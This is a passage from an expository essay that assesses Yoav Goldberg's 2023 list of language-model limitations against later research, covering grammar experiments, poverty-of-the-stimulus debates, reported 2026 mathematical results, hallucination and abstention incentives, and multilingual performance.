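Marcus also has a more general objection that cannot be answered with better scores. In 2023 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested that ChatGPT had patches of competence separated by regions of incompetence. Marcus replied in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that a broken clock is right twice a day, yet nobody says it has patches of understanding of time.

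Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected with an example. ChatGPT had wrongly answered "four" when asked how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and a young adult with a learning disability had given Hinton the same answer. Hinton asked whether Marcus would conclude that this person understood nothing.

Marcus answered that almost any correct behaviour can have several causes, so psychologists look at errors and at how well someone generalises to new cases to identify the cause. His example was Minerva, a language model that could do two-digit arithmetic but failed altogether at four-digit multiplication. He took this as a sign that it was matching patterns in stored examples and had not learned what multiplication is.

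Goldberg has his own evidence that appearances mislead. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, a paper he co-wrote and announced in August 2025, is about the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write before answering. He and his colleagues found that people who read this text usually form a wrong story about how the model reached its answer.

Marcus recommends studying models' errors and how they generalise. Researchers also use this method to study what the models know of grammar, and Goldberg helped to start that work. In 2016 he published a study with Tal Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux on whether LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, can learn dependencies that rest on syntax. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, who defend the generative side, name this study in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* as the start of a line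 of research that compares a model's preferences between nearly identical sentences.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, explain how an agreement test, such as choosing between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", rules out some shortcuts. The preceding words are the same for both verbs, so the plausibility of the sentence cannot decide the result, and adding words between subject and verb rules out simple word counts. They cite the 2016 study as evidence that neural networks already had the rudiments of agreement. In later tests, GPT-2 preferred the right verb for every plural subject and 79 per cent of singular ones, while people got 85 per cent right.

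They also describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that comes closer to what Marcus asked for. The training text resembled English, but the verb always stood right next to its subject, so the text fit equally well with the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. When the researchers then put another noun between the subject and the verb, the models made the verb agree with the subject.

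A model that is right only by accident, like a broken clock, cannot pass a test like that. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks are weaker evidence, because even a model based on word counts does fairly well on parts of one widely used grammar test, as Futrell and Mahowald note. Behaviour can show that a model has learned a rule if the experimenter has excluded shortcuts. Such tests are harder to design for reference or truth, which matter more to Marcus than grammatical agreement does. In a philosophical survey, Millière and a colleague (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

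### Katzir on engineering and explanation

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, makes the generative case in lecture slides from January 2026 titled *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*. Katzir compares treating a language model as a theory of human language to a "biplane theory" of flight. A biplane's ability to fly does not make it an explanation of how birds fly.

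Katzir argues that a theory of human language must separate what speakers know from how they perform. "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" obeys the rules of English, but hardly anyone can follow it. Linguists say that speakers know the rule but run out of memory. People also make errors like "The key to the cabinets were missing" when they are in a hurry, but they make fewer when they have time. Katzir sees no such division in language models and takes their errors as gaps in knowledge.

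He also distinguishes whether a sentence is correct from how probable it is. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is correct but very improbable, while the sentence about the missing key is incorrect but fairly probable. A language model produces only probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald agree that grammaticality and probability can differ. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. But they point out that length, rare words and plausibility also affect people's judgments of grammaticality. Linguists deal with this by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect, and researchers can do the same with models.

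Katzir's other objection is about what training rewards. He holds that a scientist should choose the hypothesis H that gives the smallest total of

|H| + |D : H|

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D : H| is the length of the data when described with its help. A hypothesis that simply lists the data makes the second term tiny but the first enormous. Training a language model lowers only the second term, which corresponds to prediction loss. As an illustration he gives a puzzle with the strings abbcdd, aaabcccd and aabbbccddd. The rule is that there are as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. ChatGPT failed to find it, and Katzir argues that this was no accident, because nothing in its training objective favours a short rule.

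Futrell and Mahowald have a good answer to this argument, though not to the puzzle itself. Older theory predicted that a network large enough to memorise its training data would do badly on new data. Researchers found instead that as networks grow, the error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again. Futrell and Mahowald take this as a sign that large networks tend towards simple patterns, probably because of how training adjusts them. A preference for simplicity can therefore exist without a term for it in the formula. This does not settle whether it is the same preference that children have.

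### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for an inborn capacity is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more about grammar than their input could teach, so some of that knowledge must be innate. In Yang and colleagues' version, a child has to find the right rule among many candidates. The child hears limited input that fits several of them, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. If a learner with no special bias could not do so from the same input, children must have such a bias.

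Questions are a standard example. To turn "The man who can swim will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. Sentences that would show a child whether to move the main-clause auxiliary or the first one make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children by one count and about 0.2 per cent by another. Children follow the right rule by about age four and a half.

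For decades linguists could only estimate what an unbiased learner would get from such input. Lan and colleagues use neural networks as rough stand-ins for such a learner. Their article appeared online in 2024, and *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (Tel Aviv University, 2026) announced its publication in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The article responds to work by Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who found that networks learn how a word such as "who" links to a gap later in the sentence, and where such gaps cannot occur. They concluded that the input is rich enough after all.

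Lan and colleagues chose harder cases. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "to" is inside the subject of a clause. Removing "you" makes the sentence acceptable, because it leaves a second gap after "annoy" that allows the first. Linguists call the first gap a parasitic gap. A similar rule, across-the-board movement, covers sentences joined by "and", such as "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

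To test a model, the researchers gave it the sentence up to "annoy" and compared the next words:

Δ = S(you) − S(soon)

Here S is surprisal, another name for the prediction loss on a single word. A positive Δ means the model gave the grammatical continuation a higher probability, even if only slightly. The researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. GPT-3 did best, passing 40.9 per cent of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board sets. No other model passed more than 18.1 and 30.1 per cent, respectively. None of the seven models had gone through RLHF.

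Since "you" is a very common word, a model might assign it a higher probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. Lan and colleagues therefore also tested whether Δ was higher after "who" than after "that", where no gap belongs. GPT-3 and GPT-j, another large model, did well on this measure, but they were trained on far more words than any child hears. GPT-2 scored below 80 per cent.

To test whether the networks or the text were at fault, the researchers added a couple of hundred simple examples to the English Wikipedia and trained a Transformer on the result. On the comparison between "who" and "that", its score rose from 14.4 to 65.5 per cent for parasitic gaps and from 56.7 to 97.2 per cent for across-the-board movement. This suggests that the network could learn much of the pattern but that Wikipedia contained too little evidence of it. However, the simple preference for "soon" over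 "you" in parasitic gaps rose only from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent. The researchers trained the network only once and call their conclusion tentative.

In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) blame some of the failures on the test sentences. "John's talking to" can be short for "John is talking to", which changes the structure. Removing such sentences raised GPT-2's score on the simple preference only from 5.6 to 7 per cent. On ten new sets of sentences with clearer wording, such as "the story about", the score rose to 60 per cent.

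Ten sets are too few to establish much, and six passes could easily be luck. The new sentences also replaced "you" with names such as Anna. These are less common, so "soon" can more easily get a higher probability than the name, whether or not the model has learned about gaps. Comparing "who" with "that" largely removes this problem, and the score in that comparison rose less, from 69 to 80 per cent. Pistotti and colleagues make a fair case for better test sentences, but they do not overturn the original result.

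Yang and colleagues trained small models on amounts of text closer to what children hear, using transcribed speech and simple writing. They tested the models on questions, islands (the places where gaps cannot occur), reflexive pronouns and the contraction "wanna". In one condition they removed the sentences that directly show the right rule. With only 10 million words, Transformers still scored above chance (50 per cent) on all four, with 77.7 per cent on "wanna", 68.2 on islands, 55.7 on questions and 52.8 on reflexives.

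More text helped with most of these but not with questions. At 100 million words, with the direct evidence left in, the models scored 81.5 per cent on islands and 73.1 on reflexives, but only 51.9 on questions, which is no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also tried building in biases, including one towards sentence structure. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the phenomena tested.

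These results weaken the claim that learners need innate syntax to acquire such rules, because networks without it learn some of them from modest amounts of indirect evidence. They do not show that a network can learn as a child does. The generative argument remains strongest for questions, where children succeed and the small models score barely above chance.

### Learning about language from something unlike a person

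Katzir rejects language models as a theory of human language and holds that they have not yet challenged linguistic theory, but he finds it "potentially interesting" to use them as proxies, as he and his co-authors did. Like Goldberg, he therefore accepts that a model need not resemble a person to be informative, though the two disagree about how much researchers have learned from models so far.

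Chomsky rejects even this. In an email that Marcus published in 2023, he argued that the models work as well for languages humans cannot acquire as for those they can, so we learn nothing about language from them. The results on parasitic gaps fit badly with the idea that networks learn everything equally well, because the networks learned simple gaps but not parasitic ones from the same text. Such differences give us information about the text, even if not about people.

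Futrell and Mahowald go further than Katzir, arguing that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it are likely to have something in common. They cite the precedent of vision, where networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in animals' visual systems. They acknowledge that the evidence for language is less clear.

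Much of this dispute lies outside Goldberg's own work. In *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)*, a reply to a speech by Bender, Goldberg (2024) distinguishes natural language processing from computational linguistics, which uses computers to answer questions about language. He says he entered his field to build algorithms and applications that work with language. Katzir's point that engineering is not explanation therefore does not count against most of Goldberg's work, but it does apply to his claim that the models reveal how language is structured. That claim needs support from controlled studies like those on agreement.

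In the same essay, Goldberg takes a broad view of what counts as language. When researchers in his field turned to reasoning, he first thought their work was no longer about language. He changed his mind because people reason in language and because working out what a speaker intends takes reasoning.

By November 2025, Goldberg had pinned a post to his Bluesky profile saying that looking at deep learning through the lens of natural language processing had been "expanding", but that looking at large language models that way is "mostly limiting". The post gives no reasons. In 2024 he had wanted to widen his field to include what the models could do, but he now seemed to doubt that its approach suited them.

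## The limits Goldberg named and how they stand in 2026

Goldberg ended his January 2023 essay with what he called an informal and incomplete list of limits that he did not find boring. Its seven entries are relating texts about the same event, a notion of time, knowledge of knowledge, numbers and mathematics, rare facts, data hunger, and the lack of separation between language ability and factual knowledge. The entry on mathematics is the most outdated in 2026.

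### Events, time and rare facts

A language model is trained on text as one long stream or as independent pieces. Goldberg argued that if several newspapers report the same fire, a model cannot determine whether they describe one fire or several similar ones. A reader who couldn't tell the difference might count the same ten deaths three times. Goldberg concluded that the models could not form a coherent view of the world from everything in their training data.

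A commenter named MiladInk objected that people were already using ChatGPT to translate JavaScript programs into Python, which looks like relating two texts. But the first text is in the prompt and the model writes the second, whereas Goldberg was concerned with documents scattered across the training data.

Models have become very good at connecting passages within a prompt. In October 2026 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was struggling with a long, badly written proof by an OpenAI model. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what one part of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it combined claims "from all over the paper" into a reasonable answer. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist married to Moshkovitz, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*.

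Goldberg made a similar complaint about time. Some texts call Obama the current president, some say he no longer is, and others call Trump or Biden the current president. Unless the texts mention dates, a model cannot determine which came later or what is true now, and it may treat all of them as valid. MiladInk asked whether developers could fix this by giving the model the date of every text.

He was less sure about rare facts. Because models favour what is common and probable, he doubted that they could recall something mentioned only once or twice, or list every instance of something. Learning such a rare fact barely lowers a model's average loss, which fits his suspicion.

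Web search eases all three problems. A chatbot can fetch a page published this morning, compare several reports of one event, or find the website of an obscure restaurant. The model can then work from text in its prompt, which it does well, instead of relying on what it learned in training. But this only helps if the model searches when it should, which requires some ability to detect gaps in what it learned.

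### Mathematics

Goldberg called the models "really ill-equipped to perform math", partly because tokens don't correspond conveniently to numbers. A tokenizer might split 12345 into 123 and 45, but 1234 into 123 and 4. The token 123 would then stand for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230 in the second. He also saw no good way for a model to learn relations such as "greater than" consistently. He was surprised that the models could do any math at all and suspected they would "not get very far without some more explicit modeling".

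Language models have since solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems in all.

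In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026) announced the news in a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many readers scolded him for using a demeaning term that he added a note saying he was joking.

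On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere in the stricter sense used in calculus. Two spaces are the same in topology if there is a reversible map between them that is continuous in both directions, and the stricter sense requires the map to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical.

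A counterexample must rule out every smooth map, so a computer cannot find one just by trying maps one by one. Mathematicians use an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are the same. If the quantity differs, no smooth map between them exists. The OpenAI model gave two proofs with different invariants, and Lean has checked one of them.

It is harder to say how original these proofs are. One of the two topology proofs follows a programme that Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes helping to develop as a research mathematician. The October release also included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that this paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another proof settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems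 even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote while reading the model's version that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Goldberg's old description of GPT-3 as an "interpolator" does not fit that proof well. It might fit some of the others, but a great deal of human mathematics also consists of combining known methods.

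These results refute Goldberg's forecast unless developers have since added the "explicit modeling" he asked for. In context, he seems to have meant a better way of representing numbers and their relations. The candidates are reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and tools. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide a better representation, because it changes how a model uses its tokens without changing the tokens. Written reasoning helps a great deal by letting a model carry digits line by line, but those lines consist of the same tokens he thought unsuitable. Models also write far more of this reasoning than they used to. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average October result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens.

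Tools are the best candidate. A calculator represents numbers explicitly, and Lean works with exact definitions and rules. In March 2023, a commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to models connected to the mathematics program Wolfram. However, the Navier–Stokes proof does not seem to have come from Lean. According to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI also said it got most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders cannot tell how much the models relied on calculators or other programs, because OpenAI published its prompts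 and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

So Goldberg's forecast was wrong on the most natural reading. It would be right if any extra training or computing counted, but then it would predict little more than that the models of 2023 needed improvement. His narrower complaint about numbers may still be fair, because proving a theorem mostly involves reasoning about symbols, and a model could do that well while still handling long numbers clumsily. He was also open to correction. When commenters suggested fixes for his limits in January 2023, he told them to go ahead and said they could discuss it once it was done.

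### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some of Goldberg's reasons for caution about impressive results came from his own group's experiments. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Goldberg and colleagues gave BERT and similar models factual sentences with a word missing, then reworded the sentences without changing their meaning. The models often filled the gap differently. A person who knows which network first broadcast a television series will give the same answer whether the question says "premiered on" or "originally aired on". A model that changes its answer has probably learned something about the phrase as well as the fact.

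*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), by Shapira, Goldberg and colleagues, takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unconscious cues. The researchers tested whether language models can work out what people believe, for instance where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. The models had some of this ability, but they struggled with examples designed to defeat shortcuts, which suggested that they relied on superficial patterns. Goldberg (2024) was similarly wary when a Google DeepMind system played grandmaster-level blitz chess without searching ahead, and called many of the reactions "over-the-top".

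These experiments tested much weaker models, so they are poor evidence about current ones. The suspicion that a model used shortcuts is also weaker when Lean has checked its proof, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of any hints in the problem's wording.

### Knowledge of knowledge

Mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a plausible proof is correct. Most questions people ask chatbots have no such checker, so the model itself has to distinguish knowledge from guesses. Goldberg argued in January 2023 that training gave it no explicit way to do this, since it predicts the next token in either case. He granted that developers had trained ChatGPT to show some caution, but observed that once it began writing an answer, it soon made things up, even on subjects it had earlier said it knew nothing about.

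Three months later, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) explained how training can cause this. He credits the core of the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory, not requests to summarise a given text or write a story.

Suppose a trainer shows a model the question "What are common causes of flu?" with a good human answer to imitate. If the model already has the relevant knowledge, the example teaches it to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, it may memorise this particular answer, which does no harm but is of little use for other questions. Or it may generalise, and learn to give a confident answer when it doesn't know one. The trainer cannot leave out the harmful examples, because nobody knows exactly what the model knows.

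The same problem affects developers who train a cheaper model to imitate ChatGPT's answers, as many were doing at the time. Because the two models have learned different facts, the cheaper one may learn to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from inventing answers, because such answers are usually wrong and so score badly over time. But a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it. Goldberg therefore suggests first teaching the model by imitation to say it in some cases. He would then give a high reward for a right answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

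For example, suppose a right answer earns 10 points, "I don't know" earns 2 and a wrong answer costs 10. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 2 only when p is above 0.6. At 90 per cent, the model should answer, for an average of 8 points. At 30 per cent, answering would lose 4 points on average, so it should output "I don't know" for 2 points. If wrong answers and "I don't know" both earned nothing, guessing would score higher on average than "I don't know" at any probability above zero.

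The scheme also rewards a model for separating answers that are likely to be right from guesses. A model might have a 95 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 25 per cent chance on the rest. It would average 2 points if it answered everything, and 5.5 if it answered only the first half and said "I don't know" to the rest. But the rewards need careful tuning. If "I don't know" earned 9 points instead of 2, the model would score best by abstaining unless its chance of being right was above 95 per cent. Goldberg worried about models that abstain too often and called the problem an open research question.

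Current models differ widely in how often they guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge. In late October, the firm had reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

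The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it does not measure how often the model's answers are false. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 90 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest gives about 6 wrong answers, while one that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest gives about 9, despite its lower rate. A model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect rate of zero without answering any questions.

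Even so, the large gap between 4 and 59 per cent suggests that developers can get a model to hold back when it lacks an answer, as Goldberg hoped, and that some have made this a much lower priority than others. His complaint that the models have no knowledge of knowledge is now too strong as a generalisation, though it is still a fair warning about some of the most capable ones. The rates do not measure whether a cautious model also withholds answers it could have given, which was his other worry.

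### Data hunger and other languages

Goldberg called data hunger "perhaps the biggest technical issue" with the models. They had learned from trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. The comparison alone did not interest him much, because a useful model need not learn as a person does. One reader replied that evolution had in effect trained the human brain on the language of countless ancestors. Goldberg answered that evolution cannot have supplied the kind of thing models learn from text, since nobody is born with a full vocabulary or knowledge of a particular culture.

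The consequence for other languages disturbed him, because most have far less digital text than English. He expected developers to struggle to match the models' English results in his native Hebrew, and even in German, French, Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Instruction tuning might reduce the amount of text needed, but people would have to write new instructions for each language. Another obstacle was that models, he believed, learn a lot from code paired with explanations, and those explanations are also mostly in English.

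A reader called nirbenz wondered whether the models' grasp of structure in English might carry over to other languages. Evidence soon suggested that it did. In March 2023 OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 did better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had done in English. The 24 included Welsh, Latvian and Swahili, which have much less text online than the languages Goldberg was worried about.

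Translated tests cannot answer Goldberg's second argument. He thought that translating a Hebrew question into English, running the model and translating the answer back would work only superficially, because languages come with their own places, stories and customs. Communities differ in what they mean by "politeness", "violence" and even "a city", and English text will not contain much of this knowledge.

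*Global MMLU* (2024), by Singh, Romanou and colleagues, shows why a high score on a translated test is weak evidence of local knowledge. They found that 28 per cent of MMLU questions depend on culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that require knowledge of geography, 84.9 per cent concern North America or Europe. A model could therefore do very well on the Hebrew version while knowing little about daily life in Israel. A fairer test would use questions that speakers of each language wrote about their own region.

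So Goldberg underestimated how much ability would transfer between languages, but that success does not settle his point about culture. He claimed that the models fall short of "inclusive" language understanding, a phrase from the end of his essay. Such understanding includes knowing what Hebrew speakers take for granted as well as being fluent in Hebrew.

### Separating language from facts

The last limit on Goldberg's list is that a model's parameters store knowledge of grammar and reasoning together with facts about particular people and places. He thought separating the two would help with several of the other limits. Developers could reuse the language component and supply local knowledge for each culture, which would reduce the need for data. They could also control biases more easily. The model might get knowledge of knowledge "almost 'for free'", presumably because it could check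 whether its store of facts contained an answer.

Many researchers were already working on retrieval, in which a program fetches relevant documents for a model to read before it answers. Goldberg suspected that a more fundamental approach existed, though he admitted that his intuitions about such things had not been great in the past. Web search in current chatbots is a form of retrieval. It gives the model new facts but leaves the old ones in its parameters, so the model still has to choose between a page it found and what it learned in training. A reader named borisgin suggested replacing the one large network with many small expert networks.

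Developers have made progress on some of the other limits without the clean separation of facts from language that Goldberg wanted. Neither the low guessing rates of some models nor GPT-4's results in Welsh and Swahili required it. Separation could still make it easier to correct an outdated fact or add knowledge of a neglected culture, because developers could change the facts without retraining the part that handles language.
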